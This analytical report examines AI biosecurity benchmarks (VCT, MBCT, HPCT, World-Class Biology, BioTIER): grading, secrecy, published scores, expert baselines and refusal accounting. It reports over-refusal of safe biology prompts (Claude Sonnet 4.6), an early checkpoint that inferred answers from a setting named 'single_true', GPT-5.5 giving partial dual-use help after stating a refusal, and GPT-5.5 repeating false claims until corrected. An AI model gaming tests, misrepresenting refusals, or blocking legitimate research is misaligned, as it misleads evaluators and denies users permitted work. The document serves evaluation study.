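One model's scores on the two tests are harder to compare directly. Beam scored 61% on the HPCT and 48.5% on the MBCT, but it didn't necessarily know more about dangerous viruses than about routine laboratory work. The HPCT questions may be easier for models, or they may have fewer statements. As the table shows, a model that judges 90% of statements correctly could score 66% on one test and 35% on another just because the number of statements per question differs. Reflection gives the range for this number for the MBCT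 and the VCT but not for the HPCT.

A test of 100 questions is also too small to separate models with close scores. Reflection ran the HPCT three times on each model, for 300 attempts per model, and Beam beat the second-placed model, GLM-5.2, by one correct answer.

Running the test more times makes the score on these questions more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other questions about the same viruses. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's HPCT score as 64.7%, plus or minus 0.2 points. A margin that small can only describe variation between runs. If the 100 questions were a random sample of all the questions experts might have written, the margin would be closer to 10 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than a 10-point margin suggests, because all the models answer the same questions.

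### World-Class Biology

SecureBio built WCB to detect when a model can stand in for a scientist with rare, specialised expertise. In a note published with Donoughe's article, Mueller compares the test to FrontierMath, a collection of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. Human experts score below 15% on WCB, and Mueller says this is because success often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to find by searching.

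WCB has 96 questions about 46 research scenarios, with one to six questions on each. They involve tasks such as designing experiments and working out what a finding in one species implies about another. Some of the material is dual-use and some is not hazardous. For each question, an expert has written an explanation of the right answer and a rubric listing points that the answer must contain and errors that it must not contain. The model being tested is not given either.

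An invented example shows how such a rubric works. A grower keeps two groups of the same orchid in neighbouring rooms, with the same light, water and feed. The heating in one room fails for three weeks in autumn, and only the plants in that room flower. The model has to explain what probably triggered the flowering and how the grower could check.

The rubric might have two must-have points: the answer names the cooler temperature as the trigger, and it proposes cooling some of the other plants while keeping everything else the same. It might also have one must-not-have point, which is giving shorter days as a cause, since both groups had the same light.

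One model names the cold as the cause and proposes the right experiment, so it gets the mark. Another names the cold but suggests moving some plants into the garden, which would also change their light and water, so it misses a must-have point. A third names the cold and proposes the right experiment, but fails because it adds that shorter autumn days probably helped, which is a must-not-have point. The must-not-have point prevents a model from earning credit by listing every possible cause.

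Many keen gardeners could answer this question. To make it more like a WCB question, the trigger would have to be something one grower had noticed over 20 years and never published. A model could still get the answer by reasoning from published facts about related plants, or by combining scattered clues no one had put together. SecureBio thinks models do something similar on the VCT, drawing on fragments from papers, online forums and patents. A correct WCB answer can therefore be more impressive than a correct exam answer, if the question is new to the model.

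Rare knowledge is also hard to check, because few people are qualified to say whether a question's rubric is right. A reviewer may find the expert's explanation convincing without being able to tell whether another specialist would dispute it. Donoughe writes that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics they consider uncontroversial. A low human score could mean that a question is very hard, or that its answer is one specialist's opinion.

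A model may lose several marks for a single mistake in interpreting a scenario, so WCB's 96 questions provide less independent evidence than 96 unrelated questions would.

### Who marks the answers

Software can mark a multiple-response question by comparing two sets of letters, but a human or AI grader has to read a WCB answer and decide whether it meets the rubric. In the orchid example, a model might write that "stress from the heating failure" caused the flowering. One grader might accept this as a reference to the cold, and another might reject it as too vague.

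Reflection used a jury of three AI models to mark WCB and counted an answer as correct if at least two accepted it. If each model were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may well misjudge the same answers. If all three always made the same mistakes, the jury would be no more accurate than one model.

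Reflection's jurors were also among the models it compared, so they marked their own answers. The exception was GLM-5.2, which served on the jury in a compressed form and marked the answers of a nearly identical model. The majority rule limits any favouritism, because one juror can't pass an answer alone. The best score in the comparison was 47.9%, from a model that was not on the jury. Every juror, at least in the version that took the test, therefore scored less than half and had to rely heavily on the rubrics when marking.

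Checking an answer against a list is easier than producing it, which makes automated grading more plausible. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes an automated grader that matched human experts at marking biology answers with the researchers' own rubrics, a finding RAND calls preliminary. RAND tested 11 models, and the best performers, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, are now very old, so the answers were probably simpler than those graders have to judge today.

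A grader may reject a correct answer because the wording is unusual or because the model found a valid explanation that the expert didn't consider. It may also accept a wrong answer that mentions all the required points but contains an error the rubric doesn't list. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. These errors would slightly raise the score of a model that is right 20% of the time, to 22%, and noticeably lower the score of one that is right 70% of the time, to 64.5%.

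The problem of valid but unexpected answers is likely to grow. Donoughe argues that once models outperform the most capable scientists, experts can no longer supply the correct answers that such tests depend on. SecureBio is now working on tasks in which a model predicts the outcome of an original experiment and is graded against the actual result. Donoughe acknowledges that this won't work for judging a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear.

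Reflection used its own jury, so a WCB score in its report may not be comparable with one from SecureBio. A stricter or more lenient jury could shift every model's score by several points for the same answers.

### What each test can show

| Test | Questions | Subject | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 (279 in the second edition) | Practical virology, without the most hazardous material | Multiple-response, often with images |
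| MBCT | 200 | Routine molecular biology | Multiple-response, text only |
| HPCT | 100 | Practical work with high-concern human viruses | Multiple-response, text only |
| WCB | 96, in 46 scenarios | Rare expert knowledge across biology | Free text, marked with a rubric |

The HPCT is the most directly relevant to misuse because its questions concern viruses that experts consider dangerous. A high score is good evidence that a model can recognise the right advice about practical problems with those viruses. But the test lists the right advice among wrong statements, so a model might pick out a true statement that it would never have thought of by itself.

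WCB removes this help, so it is better evidence of what a model can come up with unaided. But it is a less specific measure of danger, because SecureBio and Reflection both publish a single WCB score for hazardous and harmless material together. If the score rises by nine points, readers can't tell whether the model has improved at dual-use biology or only at harmless subjects.

In all four tests the model gets a single turn, a limitation Cai described for the VCT. This could make a model look less useful than it is, because a real user can ask follow-up questions and report back on what happened. The tests could also make a model look more useful than it is, because an expert has written each question clearly and included the right details. SecureBio accepts that asking such questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner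 to the point where they need this kind of help.

None of the four scores measures risk. According to the outline for NTI's working group, neither do evaluations of human performance or the strength of safeguards.

### Should the questions stay private?

SecureBio has published the VCT's methods and some example questions, but the HPCT, the MBCT and WCB are private. One reason is that if the questions and answers appeared online, a later model might memorize them in training, and its score would no longer measure what it could work out. The other is that expert solutions to hard practical problems with dangerous viruses could help someone who wanted to cause harm and was stuck on one of those problems.

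SecureBio puts unique sequences of characters, called canary strings, in its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the answers and reports only overall scores, so that the developer can't train its model to do better on particular questions.

These protections are weaker when a company licenses a test and runs it in-house. Reflection's jury needed the WCB rubrics and explanations to mark the answers, so Reflection must have had them. Reflection could also see how its model did on each question. SecureBio then depends mainly on the company to honour the contract's ban on training with the tests. SecureBio says its procedures prevent harmful misuse even if a company breaks the contract, but it does not explain how. SecureBio does not offer open licences for one test that it considers especially sensitive, in which a model uses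 biological design tools to enhance a pathogen. It keeps that material for independent assessments.

Because the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust SecureBio's judgement about what they measure. Ho and Berg argue that readers can interpret public tests by looking at sample questions, but can do little more than trust the results of an undisclosed test. They were writing mainly about tests that developers had built for themselves. SecureBio has less reason than a developer to make a model look safe, but an independent organisation can still write an ambiguous question or a mistaken answer key. The disagreements over the VCT's answers show that this is a practical concern, and outside scientists can't check the HPCT for similar problems.

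The case for secrecy is strongest for the HPCT, where publishing the answers could be dangerous and would also ruin the test. Misuse is hardly a concern for the MBCT, which covers methods that any molecular biologist learns, or for the harmless part of WCB. SecureBio needs to keep those questions private only while it wants to use them. Once models do too well on a harmless question for it to distinguish between them, SecureBio could publish it with its rubric and let other specialists judge the quality.

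It could also publish more about the questions that have to remain private. The average number of statements in an HPCT question would let readers calculate the score that guessing would produce, without revealing anything about a virus. Nor would it reveal anything about a virus to report how often reviewers disagreed about an answer, or how often two graders gave the same WCB answer different marks. Ho and Berg similarly complain that developers' reports often omit important details that seem unlikely to be hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three tiers of reporting to balance openness against the danger of spreading hazardous information or drawing attention to it.

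The best available check on the HPCT's answer key would be for virologists with no connection to SecureBio to review a sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share they disputed. Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, even a small share of disputed statements would change how much weight a high score deserves.

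## What have models scored, and what does beating every expert mean?

According to SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The model still got many questions wrong. Its best results range from 53.5% on the VCT to 68.4% on the HPCT, but the experts' scores were much lower.

### The published scores

The latest SecureBio results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises them. As of early October, SecureBio does not appear to have published a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4. SecureBio's public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio tests every model with identical settings, so the dashboard's scores are easier to compare than figures from separate reports.

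One model can have several scores on the same test, depending on the settings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers sometimes report the same test in different ways, and gave the VCT as an example. Astra has three published VCT scores. SecureBio measured 57.8% after leaving out the questions the model refused. OpenAI measured 55.8% in its own run, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct.

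The table below therefore includes the configuration behind each score. The VCT scores for older Claude and Gemini models come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* tracker. It is a secondary source, but its figure of 44% for OpenAI's o3 agrees with the 43.8% in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an article about the test's release. A dash means the table has no score for that test.

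| Model | Configuration | VCT | MBCT | HPCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release checkpoint, filters off, refused questions left out | 57.8% | – | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Best result from any version tested, filters off | 53.5% | 60.0% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Later pre-release checkpoint, filters off | 52.0% | 56.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Refused questions left out | – | – | – | 57.2% |
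| GPT-5.2 Pro | Refused questions left out | – | – | – | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Refused questions left out | – | – | – | 56.2% |
| Beam (open-weight) | Reflection's own run | – | 48.5% | 61% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TakeoverBench's list | 48% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | TakeoverBench's list | 43% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | TakeoverBench's list | 40% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TakeoverBench's list | 38% | – | – | – |
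| o3 | Result published with the VCT | 43.8% | – | – | – |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may come from different versions of the model, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives only the strongest result on each test. SecureBio tested the launch candidate and a railfree version, and it ran some tests both with and without Codex, OpenAI's harness. SecureBio reports about 68% on WCB with or without Codex.

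### How the scores have changed

Models improved fastest on the VCT in the test's early days. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. Over that period, the best score on the VCT questions that need no image rose more than fourfold.

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 35% on the full test, according to TakeoverBench, and o3 scored about nine points more just over four months later. Progress then slowed. The best score took another year to rise eight more points, to GPT-5.5's 52.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol added only 1.5 points.

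Sol and Astra scored almost the same in OpenAI's own runs, although Astra's 57.8% looks like a larger step. In those runs, Sol scored 55.5% on a set of 350 questions and Astra scored 55.8% on the usual 322, but refusals lowered Astra's score.

The gains on WCB have been larger but much less steady. SecureBio says GPT-5.6 Sol improved most on WCB, scoring about nine points above GPT-5.5. That comparison uses a score of 59.7% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio's April report gave a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 53.2%, which would make the gain 15 points. The higher score may come from testing the released model or from using different settings. Astra then scored about six points below Sol and slightly below GPT-5.2 Pro, a much older model.

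Six points on WCB are about six questions, so misunderstanding a single scenario could explain most of a drop like Astra's. The WCB scores are good evidence that OpenAI's recent models do well on rare expert knowledge, but weak evidence about which of those models is best.

HPCT scores have hardly changed. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, Sol between 66.5% and 68.4% depending on the configuration, and Astra 65.9%. Astra improved on the VCT but not on the HPCT, even though the two tests cover similar laboratory work. This may be because Astra became better at reading images, which would raise only its VCT score, since about two-thirds of VCT questions include an image and no HPCT questions do. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 includes a separate VCT score for questions without images. The same score for Astra would help to test this explanation.

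An average score also does not show which questions a model has learned to answer. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The study found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about the models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which the researchers theorise are relevant to real-world risks. A rise of a few points may therefore matter more than it seems if the new correct answers are to questions that earlier models could not answer.

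### What the experts scored

The VCT has the best-documented expert baseline. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. They averaged 22.1%, and a score of 30.8% was better than about 78% of the group. OpenAI rounds this up to 31% and treats it as the 80th-percentile expert score. Every recent model in the table scored well above that.

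Experts scored under 15% on WCB. They presumably answered questions written by other people, since the writer of a question would know its answer. A model that scores 68% would miss about a third of the questions, each of which its writer could answer. The WCB baseline measures how well specialists do on other specialists' rare knowledge. A model that beats it knows more of the specialists' combined knowledge than any one of them does.

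OpenAI has also collected expert baselines for some of its own tests, and models do not always beat them. In the open-answer version of ProtocolQA, the test with deliberate mistakes in published laboratory procedures, OpenAI compared its models with 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The 80th-percentile scientist scored 54%, while Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with its refusals counted as correct.

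This is surprising, because the procedures in ProtocolQA are public, while SecureBio designed the VCT around knowledge that is hard to find. On TroubleshootingBench, another open-answer test, Astra scored 48.4% and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. The difference between the two results may be due as much to how the questions were written and marked as to biology. SecureBio's tests don't show that models now outperform experts at troubleshooting in general.

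### What the 100th percentile means

In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio places the model in the 100th percentile of human experts on all four tests, by which it means that the model outperformed every expert who took each test. But experts often answer only some of the questions, so the comparison has to account for which questions each person saw.

SecureBio compared o3 with each expert on only the questions that expert had answered. Suppose a virologist answers 20 questions in their own field and gets six right, or 30%. If the model averages nine right, or 45%, over several attempts at the same questions, it has beaten that virologist, whatever it scored on the other 302 questions. The model's percentile is the share of experts it has beaten.

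On this measure, o3 beat 94% of the virologists. If the comparison included all 36, o3 beat 34 of them and two did better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model SecureBio tested that beat everyone, and GPT-5.5 was the second. The advance from the 94th to the 100th percentile could have come from overtaking just two people, so it doesn't show that models have overtaken the best virologists in the world.

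A group of 36 is also too small to include every exceptional virologist. Suppose 8% of all virologists could outscore a model on questions in their field. A random group of 36 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, since 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05. A model that beats all 36 is therefore very likely to be better at these questions than at least 90% of virologists, but some virologists might still outscore it.

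The claim that GPT-5.5 beat every expert on WCB has an exception. According to a chart caption, the model did not outperform one expert, who answered only two questions in their own field. That expert could score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone with a 15% chance of getting each question right would score at least 50% about 28% of the time, and 50% is close to GPT-5.5's average on the whole test. It's reasonable to give this result little weight, but the report should then say that the model beat every expert who answered a certain minimum number of questions.

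Small question sets can also make a model look better than it is. If an expert with the same 15% chance of getting each question right answered five questions, they would get all five wrong about 44% of the time. Any model that got one right would then count as having beaten a world-class expert.

The percentile doesn't measure how far a model outscored the experts. GPT-5.5 and its predecessors from OpenAI were already in the 100th percentile on the MBCT, HPCT and WCB, so every better model will get the same result. Readers need the scores themselves to compare new models.

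### Is the comparison fair?

In some ways the comparison favours the experts, who answered questions in their own fields and, on the VCT, could search the internet. A model taking a static test has to rely on what it learned in training, although this includes much of the published literature.

The experts may have been at a disadvantage if they had too little time or incentive to check their answers. Under strict scoring, small lapses can lower a score a lot. Suppose a virologist would judge 85% of the statements correctly with full concentration but only 78% when tired or hurried. On questions with six statements, their expected score would fall from about 38% to 22.5%, if their mistakes are independent. Lack of effort could account for some of the difference between the experts' 22.1% and GPT-5.5's 52.0%, but it would have to be severe to account for all of it.

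How much time experts should get depends on the purpose of the comparison. A virologist whose own experiment had failed might spend days on it, look through old notebooks and ask colleagues. A test with a time limit can show whether a model gives better quick advice than a specialist, which matters if people would otherwise have to ask one for help, but not whether the model would do better than the same specialist given a week. Reports on expert baselines should therefore include how long the experts had, what they earned and whether correct answers earned them more.

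Laboratories also have more than one scientist, and a group can correct an individual's mistakes. OpenAI compares models with a group of experts on the multiple-choice test it made with Gryphon Scientific. The group's most common answer to each question is right 80% of the time. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% with its refusals counted as correct, so the published scores don't show whether it would beat the group if it answered every question. SecureBio's percentiles compare models only with individuals. A group of virologists would probably do much better than 22.1% on the VCT, especially as the answer key is itself the consensus of a few virologists.

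A model can lead on both tests by being fairly good at everything, because no virologist works on every virus and method in the VCT and nobody has all the rare knowledge in WCB. This breadth is valuable in a project that would otherwise need several specialists, but it doesn't mean the model is as reliable as a specialist is in their own field.

In one of SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5, the model misinterpreted a publication and made claims that the paper did not support. When the scientist asked further questions, it repeated the false conclusions until the scientist pointed out the error. A specialist who knew the paper would probably have avoided this mistake, and a user without that knowledge might not have noticed it.

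Good evidence shows that the best models answer more VCT questions correctly than a typical virologist. The difference is large, even though the experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own fields. The stronger claim, that the models beat every expert, depends more on who took the test and how many questions each person answered.

### Can experts write down what they know?

Some sceptics think these comparisons leave out much of what makes a biologist an expert. According to Donoughe, SecureBio often hears that an AI could never exceed an experienced biologist's general abilities, because so much of the biologist's knowledge is embodied or is intuition that nobody can write down.

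He replies, as with the VCT's questions, that scientists overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, but accepts that how much of it is impossible to write down is still an open empirical question. SecureBio is still studying this, and his article does not give the data behind his conclusion so far.

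The VCT gives some support to his view, since models now answer more than half of its questions correctly. But it can't settle the dispute, because it contains only what virologists could put into words. A sceptic could accept every score in the table and still believe that the test omits the most important part of the expertise.

Donoughe's argument is more convincing about judgement than about physical skill. A scientist who decides that a result looks wrong can often explain why if asked carefully, even if the decision felt like intuition. But a correct description may not be enough to pass on a physical skill. An experienced baker can describe how ready dough should feel, but a beginner may have to make many loaves before recognising it. Better written advice might reduce the number of failed loaves without removing the need for practice.

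Donoughe and the sceptics may disagree less than it appears. He wants people to prepare for a future in which AI could do nearly all of scientists' cognitive work, which leaves open who would do the work by hand. Both could be right, because a model might replace much of the thinking that guides laboratory work without replacing an experienced scientist's manual skill. To find out how much lacking that skill matters, researchers would have to observe people trying unfamiliar laboratory work with written advice.

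### When no expert can check the answer

Once models outperform the experts who write a test, an evaluator can no longer assume that a model's answer is wrong when it differs from the answer key. A better model could score lower because its answers account for something the experts missed.

Asking another AI model to decide may not help. In one of OpenAI's older tests, models designed DNA sequences, and other AI models predicted how well the sequences would work. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because it would become harder to tell whether a model had improved at biology or had just learned to imitate the other models' mistakes.

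SecureBio is developing prediction tasks that are scored against experimental results, so nobody needs to know the answers in advance. Donoughe gives mathematics as another example, since people can check a proof that nobody had managed to find. He argues that living things are complex enough to supply almost unlimited results to predict.

OpenAI introduced three tests of this kind with Astra, all using unpublished laboratory results. For one of them, the company Velocity Bio had measured how 411 single changes to a human protein affected its function. The model is given the results for about half and has to predict the rest. The score is R², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Astra scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and an indicative threshold of 0.60.

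The other two tests concern how viruses enter animal cells and how bacteria and the viruses that infect them evolve together. Astra did not reach OpenAI's threshold on either. The results suggest there is still plenty of room to measure improvement, even in models that have outscored the experts on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

But unlike the older tests, these have no human score for comparison. OpenAI says it is difficult to set a threshold for the protein test. It chose 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The threshold is therefore a judgement about what level of performance would be worrying, not a measure of how well an expert would do. Astra's 0.40 could be far better than any biologist's predictions or worse than a good specialist's. OpenAI could find out by asking biologists to make the same predictions with the same data and software.

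The experiments that would reveal most about dangerous abilities should not be run just to test a model. OpenAI therefore uses safer substitutes, such as a harmless protein and viruses that infect only bacteria. It acknowledges that these tests are less directly relevant to threats than the abilities they are meant to represent. A high score on a substitute would be a reason for concern, but a low score would not prove that the model is equally poor at the dangerous version.

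Test designers also have to keep the results secret, so evaluators need new experiments once a laboratory publishes its data. Designers can also give answers away by accident. In another test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some early checkpoints inferred that there was only one from a software setting whose name included "single_true". Measurement error is also a problem, because even a model that understood the biology perfectly could not predict random variation in the data.

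Other developers are looking for questions whose answers do not depend on an expert's opinion. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a test in which Claude analyses real biological datasets. Anthropic contrasts this with existing tests, including BixBench, where a model's score depends on whether its conclusions agree with those of scientists. A model can't show that it is better than the scientists on such a test, because it loses marks whenever it disagrees with them.

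Prediction tests also don't cover new theories and research directions, which Donoughe says include the most consequential science. A model could be excellent at predicting the results of experiments and poor at deciding which experiments are worth doing, or the reverse.

In conversations with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's scientists tested its research ideas by giving it a set of samples and a research aim from a study that had not yet been published. The model proposed largely the same experiments that the researchers had gone on to do, and it correctly interpreted two figures from their results. This is impressive, and the model could not have copied the study from a published paper. But the test shows only that the model could match the researchers, because if it had proposed a better study, the differences would have counted against it.

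## How do refusals change the scores?

A refusal shows that a model declined to answer a test question, or that a content filter stopped it, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused only 0.1% of the HPCT. But SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the same test and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. For models like these, how evaluators count refusals can change the score by more than the gain from one model generation to the next.

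### Raw and refusal-corrected scores

Let a be the share of questions that a model answers, and s its score on those questions. The raw score counts refusals as failures, so it is a·s. The refusal-corrected score leaves out the refused questions, so it is s.

Neither is the score the model would get if it answered everything. That would be a·s + (1 − a)·r, where r is the score it would get on the questions it refused. Nobody can observe r, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the score on the whole test could be anywhere from a·s to a·s + (1 − a).

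Here is the range for two models that both score 70% on the questions they answer:

| Share answered (a) | Score on answered questions (s) | Lowest possible score on the whole test (the raw score) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 45.5% | 80.5% |
| 10% | 70% | 7% | 97% |

The width of the range is always equal to the refusal rate, however well the model does on the questions it answers.

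The first row uses GPT-5.4's refusal rate on the HPCT. The second row's rate is close to Claude Opus 4's, though Opus 4's true range would be slightly wider. The 70% is an assumption, but SecureBio reports that both models had higher refusal-corrected scores than GPT-5.5's 64.7%. If both scored 70%, GPT-5.4 would have to answer more than about 55% of the refused questions correctly to beat GPT-5.5 on the whole test, and Opus 4 would need about 64%. GPT-5.4 might well manage that, but its published score doesn't show that it would.

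The evidence for Opus 4 is much weaker. The HPCT has about 100 questions, so Opus 4's refusal-corrected score may depend on fewer than ten of them, and one more correct answer could raise it by ten points. To warn readers about this, SecureBio plots a model as a transparent point if it refused more than a quarter of the test, and adds a warning sign if it refused more than 90%.

Even a modest refusal rate can change a ranking. On WCB, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 have refusal-corrected scores of 57.2% and 56.2%, both ahead of GPT-5.5's 53.2%. But each refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If refusals count as failures, the two older models drop to about 48% and 47%, and GPT-5.5 stays above 50%.

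### Why the refused questions are not a random sample

A model or its filter refuses the questions that look most dangerous, so the remaining answers are not a fair sample of what the model knows. They would be if answers were missing at random, as when a coffee spill makes a third of a student's exam answers unreadable.

The questions a model refuses could be harder for it than the others. If a developer removed hazardous virology from the training data, for example, the model would be least able to answer the questions it refuses, so its refusal-corrected score would be too high. The score would be too low if the refused questions were easier, which could happen if they concern methods that researchers have described many times.

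In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues found signs of both. They tested AI agents, in 22 combinations of model and harness, on 111 tasks that involved interpreting published biological data. The models did best on tasks about how easily pathogens spread, averaging 64.9% when refusals were left out. Counting refusals as failures cut this to 38.1%. On tasks about how severe a disease or toxin is, the same change lowered the average only from 27.9% to 24.8%. The models apparently refused most often in the category they were best at, so leaving out refusals removed many tasks they could probably have done.

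Within that category, the effect went the other way for Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 100% in one harness and 58% in another, because in the first it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias from refusals can't be corrected for, since both its size and its direction vary. On this evidence, "refusal-corrected" is a slightly misleading name, because the calculation removes refusals from the score but can't recover what the model would have said.

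### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), by contrast, reports two scores on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific. One is an ordinary score. The other counts as successes all refusals and "safe completions", which are replies that stay within safe limits and don't fully answer the question. OpenAI says it counts both as successes to avoid underestimating what the model can do.

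OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% without the adjustment and 83.8% with it. If refusals and safe completions earned nothing in the ordinary score, these are the two ends of the range described above, a·s and a·s + (1 − a). The 18.8-point difference is then the share of questions that GPT-5.4 did not fully answer. Dividing 65% by the remaining 81.2% gives a refusal-corrected score of about 80%.

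That matches the expert group's score, which OpenAI uses as its threshold. The same replies therefore put GPT-5.4 well below the experts, level with them or above them, depending on how one counts the refusals.

The adjusted score is most useful when it is low. If a model stays below a threshold even with all its refusals counted as correct, as Astra did on ProtocolQA, it would also have stayed below the threshold if it had answered those questions. Using the adjusted score is therefore a sensible precaution for a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

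The adjusted score is a poor way to rank models because a model that refused every question would score 100%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, had the highest adjusted score in its family at 84.1%. It may have known more or refused more, or the difference may be due to chance, since the test has only 60 questions.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Astra's raw score on this test, 63.3%, is slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, but its adjusted score, 90.0%, is over six points higher. Taken alone, the raw scores could suggest that OpenAI's models had stopped improving, and the adjusted scores that they had improved a lot. With both, a reader can work out that Astra left more questions unanswered (about 27%) and scored about 86% on the rest. That looks like a real improvement of around six points on the questions each model answered, although the two models may have answered different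 questions.

### What a railfree version settles

A model without guardrails answers nearly every question, so a, the share of questions answered, is close to 1. The range of possible scores almost disappears because the evaluator hardly has to guess how the model would have done on questions it refused.

Some uncertainty remains because the railfree version is not quite the model that the public will use. To make one, a developer has to leave out the refusal training or undo it with further training, and either could slightly change what the model can do as well as how often it refuses. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the two versions on only the questions that both answer. If they do equally well there, the difference in training has probably not affected the model's knowledge much.

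A model without refusals could still perform below its ability, for example by giving vague answers. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a railfree score is closer to a worst case, because a person who gets around some of the safeguards some of the time would probably get less help.

### Refusals that contain part of an answer

The calculations so far assume that a refusal earns no marks, but SecureBio found exceptions when it tested GPT-5.5. In some tasks with software tools, the model refused to help, suggested a safer alternative, and then did work that met some of the original task's requirements.

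Attempts that include a refusal can still earn credit. If they earned nothing, a task's raw score couldn't be higher than the share of attempts without a refusal, even if all of those attempts earned full credit. On several protein-design tasks, the raw score was higher than that share. On one of them, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every attempt and still earned some credit.

SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores for these tasks leave out every attempt with a refusal statement, whatever came after it. The rule is consistent, but the scores miss any help the model gave after declining. Someone who saw only the refusal rate would think the model had given no help in those attempts. SecureBio's scientists noticed the same behaviour in conversation, where the model's safer replies occasionally still contained dual-use information.

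It is hard to judge how serious a partial answer is from a score that records only whether the model declined. The answer might contain only general background that anyone could find, or it might supply the one point the user was missing.

### BioTIER, a test of the refusals themselves

Capability tests treat refusals as a nuisance, but a refusal is often what the developer wants. BioTIER has 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide them into three groups:

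| Group | Prompts | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Refuse for all general users |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Refuse for the public, but answer verified scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Always answer |

The third group includes harmless questions that come close to dangerous subjects, because a crude safeguard is most likely to go wrong there.

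BioTIER counts a prompt blocked by a filter as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models classify the reply by majority vote, based on whether it contains the substance of what the user asked for. A partial answer with warnings counts as an answer. SecureBio treated some GPT-5.5 replies as refusals and left them out of its capability scores. Under BioTIER's rule, some of those replies would probably count as answers.

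SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found that refusal rates on the high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model refused 47.1%. Beam's refusal rate of 64.6%, which Reflection measured itself, would be a clear improvement on that.

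Both rates are necessary because a model could get a perfect score on either one without any judgement, by refusing everything or answering everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the dangerous prompts, but it also refused almost a quarter of the safe ones, the worst result of any model. Most of the safe prompts it refused were close to the boundary between safe and dangerous, so it was not refusing to discuss biology in general.

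Refusals like these hinder researchers. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, describes his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Boyle also co-authored LatchBio's refusal benchmark, which Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*. According to Marshall and colleagues, the benchmark combines 61 routine research tasks with 46 that conceal a hazard, so it tests whether an agent notices a danger that the user hasn't stated.

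The trade-off between safety and usefulness may be weaker than Sonnet 4.6's results suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in one test and 73.5% in another a few weeks later, while the share of safe prompts it answered hardly changed.

### What the 66% leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it answered. If the 66% refusal rate covers all 398 prompts in the first two groups, Sol refused about 263 of them. It could have refused every catastrophe prompt and answered nearly all the dual-use ones, which BioTIER says verified scientists should be able to ask. Or it could have refused all the dual-use prompts and fewer than half of the catastrophe ones. The first policy would be defensible, but the second would be alarming. A separate refusal rate for each group would show which is closer to what Sol did.

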